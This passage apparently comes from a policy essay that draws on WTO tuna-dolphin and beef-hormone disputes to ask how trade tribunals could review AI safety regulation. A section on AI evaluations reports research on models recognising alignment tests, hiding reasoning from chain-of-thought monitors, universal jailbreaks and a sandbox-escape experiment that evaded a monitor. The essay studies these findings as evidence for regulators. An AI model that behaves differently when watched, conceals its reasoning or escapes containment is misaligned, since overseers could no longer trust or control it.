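The TBT Agreement's main obligations apply only to technical regulations. In earlier disputes over asbestos and sardines, the Appellate Body had said that a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, set out characteristics of that product and be mandatory. The United States disputed only the last point, arguing that the label was voluntary because anyone could sell tuna without it.

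The WTO Appellate Body (2012) disagreed, because American law banned any mention of dolphins, porpoises or marine mammals on cans of tuna that did not meet the label's conditions. Officials did not have to prove that the words were misleading. By the same reasoning, a government that created an official "safety-tested" mark for AI models and banned all other claims about testing would probably have made a technical regulation, even if developers could sell their models without the mark.

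The AI Act is plainly mandatory, but the other two conditions of this test pose more difficulty. According to da Fonseca Azevedo (2025) in *From Transparency to Standards*, Soprana argues that the Act meets all three because it applies to products that use AI, sets out their characteristics according to risk, and requires companies to comply. Soprana's paper, *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, concentrates on the Act's bans.

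That argument works only if the AI in question is a good, since the TBT Agreement does not cover services. Sekine thinks AI can be either a good or a service, and trade lawyers have no settled answer for products sold both ways, such as navigation software, which can come in a dedicated device or as an app. The most capable general-purpose models are mostly closer to services, because customers usually send requests to the developer's computers rather than receiving the model. A model with downloadable weights is harder to classify.

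If a panel treated an AI model as a service, it would apply the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its rules on market access bind a government only in the sectors it has agreed to open. Sekine thinks the EU could breach these rules by keeping an AI service off its market without having reserved the right to do so. The EU could then invoke the agreement's exceptions, which cover aims such as public order, health, privacy and safety. It would have to show that its restriction was necessary, and the judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it and how much it limits trade. Sekine concludes that the Act could survive this review, but that rules written in 1994 that rely so heavily on exceptions suit AI poorly.

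The classification also affects who bears the burden of proof. Under the TBT Agreement, the complainant must show that a rule restricts trade more than necessary, while under the services exceptions, the defending government must show that its rule is necessary. Where the evidence about risk is thin, as it often is for AI, the burden of proof could decide the case.

Da Fonseca Azevedo also doubts whether the AI Act lays down product characteristics at all, but leaves the question open. In a dispute over the EU's restrictions on seal products, the Appellate Body looked for a sufficient connection between a production method and the characteristics of the product. The AI Act's risk levels depend largely on what people use a system for, so the connection may be missing. But a panel in a dispute between Malaysia and the EU over palm oil treated being "renewable" as a characteristic of a biofuel.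 If that is right, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI system.

The answer probably varies from one part of the Act to another. High-risk systems must log events automatically, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and these requirements describe the product fairly directly. The rules on training data describe how a developer makes the product, but the data shapes what the finished system does, whereas the way a crew catches tuna does not affect the canned product. The tuna rule avoided this problem because the definition of a technical regulation expressly includes labelling requirements for production methods. A duty to run a risk management system is harder to fit within that definition, since it describes the company. Sekine notes that the Act generally lets companies design their own risk management and sets no fixed level of protection.

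The duties closest to an AI safety commitment are therefore the least likely to count as a technical regulation. Most of the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, including one to protect them against theft and attack, concern the developer's conduct, and customers mainly use these models online. A government that wanted to challenge these duties might have to do so under the services agreement. The other tests in the tuna case are still useful, partly because the judges also used calibration to decide whether the American rule met the general exceptions for trade in goods. Those exceptions closely resemble the ones for services.

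### Discrimination by a rule that names no country

The original panel rejected Mexico's claim of discrimination. It reasoned that American law set the same condition for every fleet, and that Mexico's fleet had chosen to keep setting nets on dolphins after the American fleet stopped. It added that Mexican canneries could have bought tuna from other fleets.

The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2012. It held that a rule can discriminate in effect without mentioning any country, and that a government cannot defend such a rule merely by pointing out that foreign producers could comply by changing their methods. The judges asked whether the rule made it harder for Mexican tuna products to compete with American ones or with those of other countries and, if so, whether the disadvantage came exclusively from a "legitimate regulatory distinction".

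The United States argued that private choices had kept Mexican tuna out, because many shoppers and canneries disliked the fishing method. The Appellate Body replied that the law controlled access to a label with real commercial value. WTO rules protect the opportunity to compete, so Mexico did not have to show that it would have sold more tuna with the label.

Sekine assumes that the AI Act does not discriminate, because the Act makes no formal distinction by origin. But Sekine acknowledges that a neutral rule can discriminate in effect. After the tuna ruling, a complainant would look at who bears the burden. If most of the models subject to the strictest duties came from the United States and China, and most European models escaped those duties, the complainant might easily satisfy the first part of the test. Sekine also reports that France, Germany and Italy resisted heavier duties on general-purpose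 models because they feared for European developers, and the complainant could cite this. I would not give that history much weight, since the lighter duties that resulted apply to foreign developers too.

### Calibration to risk

The United States defended its different conditions as "calibrated" to the danger that each kind of fishing posed. The Appellate Body adopted calibration as its test and required the United States to prove that its conditions passed. It accepted that setting on dolphins was particularly harmful and never said how many dolphin deaths would be acceptable. It focused on whether the conditions for other dangerous kinds of fishing matched the risks they posed.

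Some studies had found at least as many dolphin deaths in the western central Pacific as the 1,000 to 1,200 a year in the eastern tropical Pacific. American law fully addressed the harm from Mexico's fishing method but did not address deaths from most other methods outside the eastern tropical Pacific. The rule therefore failed the test of even-handedness.

The United States objected that putting observers on vessels worldwide would be expensive. The Appellate Body replied that nobody had said observers were the only solution, and that a captain's certificate might be enough in some fisheries. The cost argument was also awkward for the United States because its law already required proof that no dolphin had died if a company used a private dolphin-safe label instead of the official one.

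The fishing that the law treated most strictly was also by far the best documented. The international agreement had produced detailed records for the eastern tropical Pacific, whereas the evidence from other waters came from a few separate studies. A fleet that carries observers can look more dangerous than one without them. Similarly, an AI developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results gives regulators more evidence of danger than one that tests little. A tribunal should be careful not to treat a lack of evidence about the second developer as evidence that its models are safe.

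In July 2013 the United States issued a first correction, which required captains in other waters to certify that no dolphin had died or suffered serious injury. Mexico challenged this too. According to the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2018), the report on the last appeal in the dispute, the compliance panel examined three parts of the rule separately: which tuna could qualify, who had to certify it, and how paperwork tracked it from the boat to the can. In 2015 the Appellate Body said the panel should have considered how these parts worked together and compared them with the relative risks. It then did that analysis itself and found that the rule still discriminated. One problem was that officials could extend the stricter checks to other dangerous fisheries only in certain cases, so a fleet could pose a comparable risk and still avoid them.

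A second correction, in March 2016, filled these gaps, added training for captains and tightened the tracking of tuna from other waters. Alcover (2020) explains in *United States* that the new rule kept the three types of condition and still set different certification and tracking requirements for the eastern tropical Pacific. This time the United States won. The panels compared fishing methods mainly by the number of dolphins killed or injured each time a crew set its gear. Mexico argued on appeal that the panels should also have considered total dolphin deaths, the effect on dolphin populations and the lack of supervision in some fisheries, but the WTO Appellate Body upheld the panels' conclusion. It also found no error in their view that checks could be somewhat less exact where the risk was lower.

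Mexico had twice won its claim of discrimination, but tuna caught by setting on dolphins still couldn't carry the label. The United States had complied by making the rule stricter for other fisheries. This is encouraging because it shows that trade law doesn't always weaken safety rules, although a government could also pass a calibration test by relaxing its strictest requirements.

### Is a compute threshold calibrated?

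The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is practical because developers can estimate how many operations training will take before they finish training the model, and more computing power has generally produced more capable models.

Computing power is only a rough guide to risk. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a new model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it. Computing power also doesn't measure a developer's safeguards. If two models could give equal help to someone planning a cyberattack, but only the one with the larger training run had to be evaluated, a complainant could compare them to two fisheries where equal numbers of dolphins died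 but different rules applied.

The EU's best reply would be that the threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The tuna case suggests that having the power to designate models is not enough. American law allowed the Commerce Secretary to impose stricter conditions on other fisheries where dolphins were regularly dying, but the Secretary had not designated any when Mexico complained. The EU's case would be much stronger if the Commission could show that it regularly looked for dangerous models below the threshold and designated those it found.

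A panel would also need some way to compare the risks. AI has no equivalent of dolphins killed per set. A panel could compare how models perform on the same evaluations, but these measure ability better than they measure the chance of harm. The choice of measure could decide the result. A moderately capable model with hundreds of millions of users may cause more total harm than a stronger model with few users, even if each use of the stronger model is riskier. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach, which the compute threshold does not measure.

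A tribunal could still usefully review a standard with imperfect evidence. In 2012 the judges relied on scattered studies of dolphin deaths. The United States had to justify the distinctions it had drawn, and the studies were enough to cast doubt on them. A tribunal reviewing an AI standard would similarly ask the regulator to explain why it set the line where it did and what it had done about risky models on the other side. This is easier than deciding how much risk from AI society should accept.

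### Whether a less restrictive rule would have done as well

Mexico also argued that the United States could have protected dolphins with less harm to trade by allowing the international agreement's dolphin-safe label alongside the American one. The original panel agreed, partly because it thought Mexico's proposal would protect dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific as much as the American rule protected them elsewhere.

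The Appellate Body reversed this as well. A panel has to consider how much a rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade and how serious the consequences would be if the aim were not met. It usually compares the rule with an alternative that the complainant proposes, which must be reasonably available, restrict trade less and contribute as much to the aim. The original panel had instead compared protection in one part of the ocean with protection in another. In the eastern tropical Pacific, Mexico's proposal would have allowed the "dolphin-safe" label on tuna caught by setting on dolphins, so it offered less protection than the American rule.

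The judges also held that a rule can "fulfil" an objective to a greater or lesser degree. A government that requires AI evaluations would therefore need evidence that the tests help, but not proof that they catch every dangerous model. Sekine points out that the AI Act can keep a system off the market entirely, a restriction so severe that the EU would have to show that the requirement contributes sufficiently to safety.

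A complainant might propose that the EU accept evaluations by a foreign government's AI institute. That could be a strong alternative if the institute ran equivalent tests and gave the Commission enough detail to check them. A proposal to accept a developer's own assurances would be much weaker. It would let through some of the products that the rule was meant to stop, which is why Mexico's label failed.

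### What makes a standard international

The TBT Agreement requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the governments' aims. A regulation that has one of the aims listed in the agreement and follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government accused of overregulating AI would therefore benefit from having followed an international standard.

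Mexico said the dolphin agreement had produced an international standard and that the United States should have used it. The original panel accepted that the standard was international but found that it would not achieve American aims at the level of protection the United States had chosen. The Appellate Body disagreed that the standard was international. Using principles that the TBT Committee had adopted in 2000, it held that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without discrimination, at every stage of its work. Countries could join the dolphin agreement only if its existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico did not persuade the judges that the invitation was a formality.

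Among the groups working on AI, SC 42 would probably pass. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up this joint committee in 2017, and countries participate through their national standards bodies. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also has a good claim. It had published more than 100 AI standards by 2024 and was working on 120 more, according to da Fonseca Azevedo.

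Even if SC 42 passed the openness test, a government would not necessarily have to use its standards. The best-known ones, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, mainly cover how organisations should manage AI. They do not specify which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, or what result should stop a release. A government trying to prevent the release of models that could help make biological weapons could reasonably argue that these standards were not enough for its purpose.

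The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the requirements covered by the harmonised European standards it follows, which makes these standards very valuable to companies selling in Europe. But the bodies that write them would probably not qualify as international. CEN and CENELEC are regional organisations whose national members come from Europe and its neighbourhood. ETSI has members from around the world, but under EU law only European national standards bodies can make the key decisions on standards that the Commission requests. A European standard could still be international in substance if it adopted the text of an ISO/IEC standard.

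Delays to the European standards were also a main reason for the 2026 amendments to the Act. Under the original timetable, most duties on high-risk systems applied from August 2026, and the duties on AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws applied from August 2027. The Commission's proposal for the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It kept the compute threshold and the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. A postponement reduces the immediate burden on exporters, but it would not fix a rule that discriminated once it took effect.

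The international network of government AI institutes looks most like the dolphin agreement. It began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU, but without China. Its members have the expertise to design tests for dangerous capabilities, and a small group can work faster than a committee open to everyone. But a testing standard from a group that chooses its own members would probably not count as international. The network could send its tests to SC 42 for adoption or let any WTO member join on equal terms. Opening membership might make governments less willing to share sensitive findings, so a sensible compromise would be to develop the tests in a small group and then open the standard itself to all.

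### Ten years and an unused penalty

The first appeal ruling became binding in June 2012, more than three and a half years after Mexico's complaint. The two governments agreed on 13 months for compliance, and the United States published its first correction four days before the deadline. Mexico did not get a binding ruling against that correction until December 2015.

On 10 March 2016 Mexico asked for permission to retaliate by $472.3 million a year. The United States objected to the amount, which sent the question to arbitration on 23 March, the same day that the second correction appeared in the official US register. The Third World Network, a non-profit group that follows trade negotiations, reported that in April 2017 the arbitrator set the limit at $163.23 million a year, about a third of what Mexico had requested. The arbitrator calculated the harm from the 2013 rule, even though the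 United States had since replaced it. WTO members authorised the retaliation that May, according to another report by the Third World Network (2017), and Mexico said it would raise tariffs on American goods.

Mexico never retaliated. The panels found in October 2017 that the second correction complied, and the Appellate Body's decision in December 2018 ended Mexico's right to retaliate (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *No Mexican Sanctions on U.S. Exports as WTO Ends Dolphin-Safe Tuna Case*, 2018). Members adopted the final report on 11 January 2019 (WTO Appellate Body, *United States*, printed edition, 2019). The dispute had lasted ten years and two months, while the official deadlines allow about 32 months.

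The corrections took up most of that time. Each new version of the rule required another panel, comparison of the risks and appeal. Tuna fishing changes slowly enough that the final judgment still concerned roughly the same activity as the original complaint, but an AI regulator might revise its threshold several times in ten years.

An AI agreement could adopt the calibration test but not this timetable. A standing group of technical experts could review a threshold whenever a regulator changed it and report within a few weeks on whether models of similar risk faced similar duties. The experts would not have to agree on how much risk is tolerable, which governments will want to decide for themselves. But they would need evaluation results from developers above and below the threshold, including those with the least incentive to share them.

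## Hormone-treated beef: judging safety when the science is disputed

In the tuna dispute, both sides agreed that killing dolphins was a harm, and judges could compare fisheries by counting the deaths. In the dispute over hormone-treated beef, governments disagreed about whether eating the beef harmed anyone. The United States and Canada said that decades of research showed the hormones were safe, while the EU said that much of that research was out of date. Disputes about AI models are likely to be more like the beef dispute, with two governments citing different tests of the same model.

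### From the ban to the tariffs

Many North American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The EU began restricting the practice in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014). It later banned using six hormones for growth, on its own farms and in cattle raised abroad for the European market. Three occur naturally in people and animals (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone), and three are synthetic.

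According to the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, the United States and Canada each brought a complaint, and the same three panelists heard both. Both cases relied mainly on the WTO's food-safety agreement, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures. USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* reports that the panel found the EU had not based its ban on science, a risk assessment or international standards.

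In 1998 the Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning but agreed that the EU had not assessed the right risk. The EU's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the residues left in meat when farmers used the hormones to promote growth.

An arbitrator gave the EU 15 months to comply. On 12 May 1999, the day before the deadline, the EU told the WTO that it could not lift the ban and wanted to study the risk further. In July, WTO members authorised the United States to retaliate by US$116.8 million a year and Canada by C$11.3 million. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* gives the same figures. Both countries then put 100% tariffs on a range of European goods.

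### A second case without a ruling on the ban

The EU paid for 17 studies of the six hormones, and its scientific committee reviewed the evidence in three opinions between 1999 and 2002. The committee concluded that oestradiol could probably both start tumours and help them grow, although it could not quantify the risk from meat. It found the data on the other five hormones inadequate for a full assessment. In September 2003 the EU therefore continued to ban the same beef but on new legal grounds, making the ban permanent for oestradiol and provisional for the other five.

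The EU said it had now complied. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their tariffs. Nobody asked for a compliance panel. Instead, the EU brought two new cases against the tariffs (DS320 and DS321), which made it the complainant in a dispute about its own ban.

In March 2008 the panel found that the EU's new assessment did not justify the ban, and that the United States and Canada had broken Article 23 of the WTO rules by judging the EU's compliance for themselves. The WTO Appellate Body reversed both findings that October. But it could not decide whether the new ban was lawful, because the panel's analysis was too flawed and the facts too contested. It told the parties to start compliance proceedings and let the tariffs continue in the meantime.

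Both sides welcomed the result. The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008) reported that the EU was pleased the findings against its new ban no longer stood. Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute* quoted the US Trade Representative, Susan Schwab, as saying that a losing country must do more than claim to have complied. *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, notes in the rest of its title that the WTO had refused to reject either the ban or the sanctions.

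The United States and the EU settled in 2009. The EU opened a quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to phase out its tariffs. Canada later made a similar deal. The Congressional Research Service reported that in 2014 the EU still banned hormone-treated meat and admitted a limited quantity of beef certified as hormone-free. No WTO judge ever decided whether the 17 studies were good enough.

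Governments could settle an AI dispute in much the same way. A developer could offer a version of its model that passed the stricter country's tests, and that country could make this version easier to sell, even if the two governments still disagreed about the original. But the regulator would need a reliable way to tell the two versions apart, like the certificates used for beef.

### What counts as enough evidence

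Under the food-safety agreement, each government chooses its own level of protection, which may be higher than an international standard provides. The EU chose to accept no avoidable risk from hormones that farmers deliberately added. The United States and Canada could not defeat the ban simply by showing that most countries would tolerate the risk. A government that departs from an international standard also doesn't face a heavier burden of proof.

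The measure must still rest on a risk assessment, which for substances in food means evaluating their potential to harm health. A government can borrow an assessment from another country or an international organisation, and the assessment need not express the risk as a number. But it has to show a real possibility of harm. Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, so if a purely theoretical doubt were enough, a government could justify banning anything. The assessment must also address the particular substance and harm at issue. Its results must reasonably support the measure, though the two need not match exactly.

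The assessment can consider misuse. The 2008 panel left out evidence that farmers misplaced hormone implants or gave animals repeated doses. The judges said this was a mistake because the relevant risk was the one "in the real world where people live and work and die". By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could consider what happens when users bypass a model's safeguards, as well as when they use it as the developer intended.

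A government may also rely on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from a qualified and respected source. The judges noted that responsible governments sometimes do this in good faith, especially when the risk is life-threatening.

If there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, a government can adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7. It must base the measure on the available information, try to obtain what is missing, and review the measure within a reasonable time. Disagreement among scientists doesn't by itself justify a provisional measure, because a government can often complete an assessment despite it.

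In 2008 the parties disagreed about how much new research would make old evidence insufficient. The panel had wanted a "critical mass" of findings that undermined the fundamentals of existing knowledge. The judges thought this was far too demanding. They said new research only had to cast doubt on whether the whole body of evidence still allowed a sufficiently objective assessment, even if it did not overturn the older work. One of the EU's examples of new research was a method for measuring oestradiol that was about 100 times more sensitive than the older ones. Its results suggested that young children naturally produce less of the hormone than scientists had thought, so a small amount from meat might matter more.

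These rules would not automatically apply to AI. The TBT Agreement lists scientific and technical information as one thing to consider when assessing a risk, but it does not require a risk assessment as these rules do. Governments that wanted such a requirement for AI safety measures would have to write it into a new agreement.

### How far a panel may second-guess a regulator

Under the 2008 ruling, a panel should review the regulator's scientific work without redoing it or simply accepting it. The panel first identifies the science on which the government relied. This science may be a minority view, but it must come from a qualified and respected source and be rigorous by the standards of its field. The panel then examines whether the government's reasoning is coherent and whether the evidence sufficiently supports its conclusions. Finally, it decides whether the results of the assessment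 reasonably support the measure, but it may not decide whether the assessment is correct.

The hormones panel should have started with the EU's own assessment, but it paid too little attention to the studies in it. Instead, it asked six scientists for their views, then sided with the majority or with the opinion it found most specific and best argued. One of the six, Dr Cogliano, had said that neither side had demonstrated its position on whether oestradiol had a safe threshold, and that each was using a different assumption to interpret the evidence. His testimony arguably helped the EU, which was entitled to make a cautious assumption if respected scientists shared it. The panel never explained how the testimony fitted with its conclusion.

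A panel will find it hard to stay within these limits in practice. The hormones panel consulted experts because it could not evaluate the scientific data itself, and an expert can hardly say whether a study supports a conclusion without giving some idea of whether the conclusion is right. Still, the ruling helps a panel choose its questions. A panel can ask whether the government's studies support the claim that no dose is safe, but it shouldn't ask, as the hormones panel did, whether there is an appreciable risk of cancer. In an AI case, the panel would ask whether the regulator's tests support its claim about what a model can do, and let the regulator decide whether the model is safe enough.

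### Choosing the scientists

The panel asked three international bodies to suggest experts, and 11 of the people they named were interested and available. The parties disagreed so much about these candidates that the panel asked the parties for names as well. This brought the total to 71 people, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent a CV and information about possible conflicts of interest. All but one of them drew an objection from at least one party. The panel chose six, who answered its questions in writing and then attended a meeting where the parties could question them too.

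The EU objected particularly to Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had been members of the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which is run by two UN agencies. JECFA had assessed all six hormones, and its work was the basis of the international standards that the EU had declined to follow. Boisseau chaired its 1999 session on the natural hormones, and Boobis was one of the two people responsible for the report. In its own assessment, the EU said that JECFA's evaluations were flawed or out of date.

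The panel thought the two men's experience made them more useful. It pointed out that scientists routinely review work that contradicts their own, and that JECFA reached its conclusions by consensus, so neither man was personally defending anything. Canada warned that excluding people like them would leave very few qualified experts.

The WTO Appellate Body accepted that both experts were highly qualified and that experts may hold strong views. It also dismissed the EU's complaint about Boobis's funding from drug companies, because the EU had not linked those companies to the hormones or to other veterinary drugs. But the panel had asked the two men to judge an assessment that rejected JECFA's work, as well as to explain that work, and they had used JECFA's conclusions as their benchmark. The Appellate Body found objective grounds for doubting their independence, which was enough without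 proof of actual bias, and ruled that consulting them had denied the EU a fair hearing.

AI panels would have even more trouble finding independent experts. Many of the people who have tested the most capable models have worked for a developer or a government institute. There are only a few leading developers, so an expert's funding would often come from a company with a direct interest in the case. Suppose France restricted a model because its own tests contradicted British ones. The panel could reasonably ask a British tester how the British tests worked, but it should ask someone else whether the French tests were sound.

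The TBT Agreement offers another way to get technical advice. Under Article 14.2, a panel can set up a technical expert group on its own initiative or at a party's request. The members must have professional standing and experience in the field. Officials of the disputing governments cannot serve, and their citizens can do so only if the parties agree or the panel cannot find the expertise elsewhere. The group gives the parties a draft report for comment before finalizing it.

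Panels have almost never used these groups. They prefer to question scientists individually, as the hormones panel did after the EU suggested a similar group under the general dispute rules. The panel saw a benefit in hearing the full range of expert views, some of which a joint report might have hidden. A group would suit an AI dispute better when the parties disagree about a fact that more testing could settle, because its members could agree on a method and run the test together. But the nationality rule would be a serious obstacle. In a dispute between the United States and China, it would exclude citizens of the two countries with the most advanced AI developers unless the panel made an exception.

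### How reliable AI evaluations are as evidence

A government that restricted an AI model would probably cite evaluations as its risk assessment. Evaluation results depend partly on how hard the testers try. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that scaffolding, the software and tools that people build around a model, is still a key factor in the best performances. Two competent teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model if one built better scaffolding.

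Effort also matters in tests of safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways to get round a model's safety rules. Its testers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A team that stopped after an hour might have declared the later model secure, yet AISI found some way round the safeguards of every system it tested. Righetti argues that a model's failure on a test for a dangerous ability is reassuring, but this holds only if the testers tried hard to draw the ability out.

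It also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use if the model suspects it is being tested.

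Evaluators can look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. But models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in normal use.

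Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports similar research at OpenAI. It found that improvements in a model's initial training help it reason without writing, and that later training can give it more control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent. A developer has little reason to exaggerate this problem, so OpenAI's agreement makes AISI's findings more convincing.

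Another of AISI's results shows why a panel would have to read the details of a test. Researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

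A government that cited the 45% figure to keep the released model off its market could lose for the same reason the EU lost in 1998: the test did not examine the product that people would use. The figure would be much better support for a rule about how developers must contain their models before release, when the safeguards may not yet be in place.

### Access and provisional measures

The EU could buy hormones and pay for its own studies without the manufacturers' consent. An AI regulator often cannot study a model without the developer's cooperation. AISI tests models before and after release and works closely with developers to improve their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This cooperation gives it access that a foreign government in a dispute with the developer would probably not have. A developer that chose its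 evaluators could also favour those whose methods were least likely to find a problem.

WTO panels can draw an unfavourable conclusion when a government withholds information. An AI agreement should extend this to developers, so that a government could not defend a model as safe if its developer refused to let anyone test it properly. The same should apply if a developer makes its model harder to examine for no good reason. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and a developer should not benefit from the resulting lack of evidence.

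Provisional measures would suit AI well, since regulators rarely have complete evidence when a model is released. After a worrying result in an early test, a regulator could limit access to the model or require extra safeguards. It would have to state what it did not yet know and how it planned to find out. The ruling on the new oestradiol measurements would also support treating earlier passes on a widely used safety test as insufficient if researchers showed that models could recognise the test. The regulator would not first have to prove that any of the models was dangerous.

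A provisional measure risks becoming permanent. The EU adopted its provisional ban on five hormones in 2003, and it was still in force more than a decade later. The food-safety agreement requires a review within a "reasonable period of time" but sets no deadline. An AI agreement could make provisional measures expire after, say, six months, unless the regulator had carried out the tests it promised or the developer had refused access.

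### Whether AI has enough science to review

One objection is that AI has no settled science for a panel to consult. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many ways of monitoring AI are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. If experts cannot agree on what makes a good evaluation, a panel may be unable to tell a respectable minority opinion from a bad one.

In the beef hormone dispute, too, the experts disagreed about whether oestradiol damaged genes in living animals, whether it had a safe threshold and whether the new measurements were reliable. The 2008 ruling gave panels a way to review a safety measure without resolving such questions, and the approach is not specific to food.

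This is a good reply, but hormones differ from AI models in ways that limit it. Toxicologists had accepted ways of studying a hormone, and JECFA had been assessing these ones since the 1980s. Oestradiol also stays the same from one study to the next, whereas developers change their models often, and a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. AI evaluation researchers do examine the weaknesses of their field. For example, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, reports interviews with 25 experts from developers, governments, non-profit groups and universities about how auditing and monitoring could become harder. The main thing the field lacks is agreement on the minimum that a competent evaluation must include.

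Governments could agree on that minimum before they agree on how dangerous AI is. They could require evaluators to report which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had and how long they spent testing it. The report could also have to include how evaluators counted refusals and whether they checked for signs that the model had recognised the test. A panel could then give little weight to an evaluation that left these things out, whichever side it favoured.

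Governments should be more careful about copying the rule on minority opinions. In the hormones dispute, it protected a regulator that wanted to be stricter than others. In many AI disputes, the accused government will have been too lax, and the rule would let it excuse a skipped precaution by finding one respected scientist who thought the model was safe. That would usually be easy, because experts disagree so much about AI risk. A panel should accept a credible minority view as a reason for extra caution, but require stronger evidence from a government that uses one to justify doing less than it promised. Some governments would use extra caution as a pretext to keep out foreign models, so the panel would still need to check, as in the tuna case, that they applied the same caution to their own models.

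## The collapse of the WTO's Appellate Body and what replaced it

In both the tuna and the hormones disputes, the Appellate Body overturned important parts of a panel's ruling. No government has been able to get Appellate Body review since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments to the body's empty seats. It did so without changing the WTO's rules. An AI tribunal would probably be just as vulnerable to obstruction, since it would need the support of a few powerful states, any of which might come to dislike its rulings.

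### How one member stopped the tribunal

Appellate Body members serve four-year terms, renewable once. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints them by consensus, so one government can block an appointment by objecting at the meeting. Vacancies must be filled "as they arise", but the rules provide no other way to fill them if a government objects.

In 2016 the United States refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, an Appellate Body member from South Korea whose rulings it had criticised. From 2017 it blocked every appointment. Two of the last three members finished their terms on 10 December 2019, leaving only one when an appeal needs three. The last member left in November 2020.

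The blockade continued under Joe Biden and into Donald Trump's second term. Colombia regularly proposes to start filling the seats, and the United States refuses. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth refusal in September 2026. The 102nd came on 24 November, when Colombia spoke for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

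Some trade lawyers argued that the WTO's General Council could appoint judges by majority vote, which the organisation's founding agreement allows when consensus fails. Members never tried this. The dispute rules specifically require consensus, and a tribunal appointed over American objections might have driven the United States out of the system.

Panels have kept working throughout the crisis because the Director-General can still choose the panelists when the two sides cannot agree. The same treaty provides no such fallback for appointing Appellate Body members.

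### American objections and the replies

The United States says that the Appellate Body made law when its job was to apply it. Under Article 3.2 of the dispute rules, rulings cannot add to or reduce what members have agreed. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US government called this limit vital to its sovereignty because it protects the country from rules that Congress never approved. In October 2026, the government listed 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

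Many of the rulings the United States resents concern anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell abroad for less than their normal price. American officials used a method called zeroing, which ignored sales above the normal price and so produced higher duties. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against it. The anti-dumping agreement never mentions zeroing by name, and the United States says it never agreed to give it up. Defenders of the rulings reply that the agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and that leaving out the higher-priced sales is not fair. An AI agreement would be full of phrases like "fair comparison". If it required "adequate" evaluations, somebody would have to decide what was adequate, and a government that lost would be tempted to say that the judges had invented the answer.

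Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five specific American complaints: missed deadlines, former members who stayed on to finish cases, opinions on questions that did not need answering, review of domestic law, and the treatment of earlier rulings as precedent.

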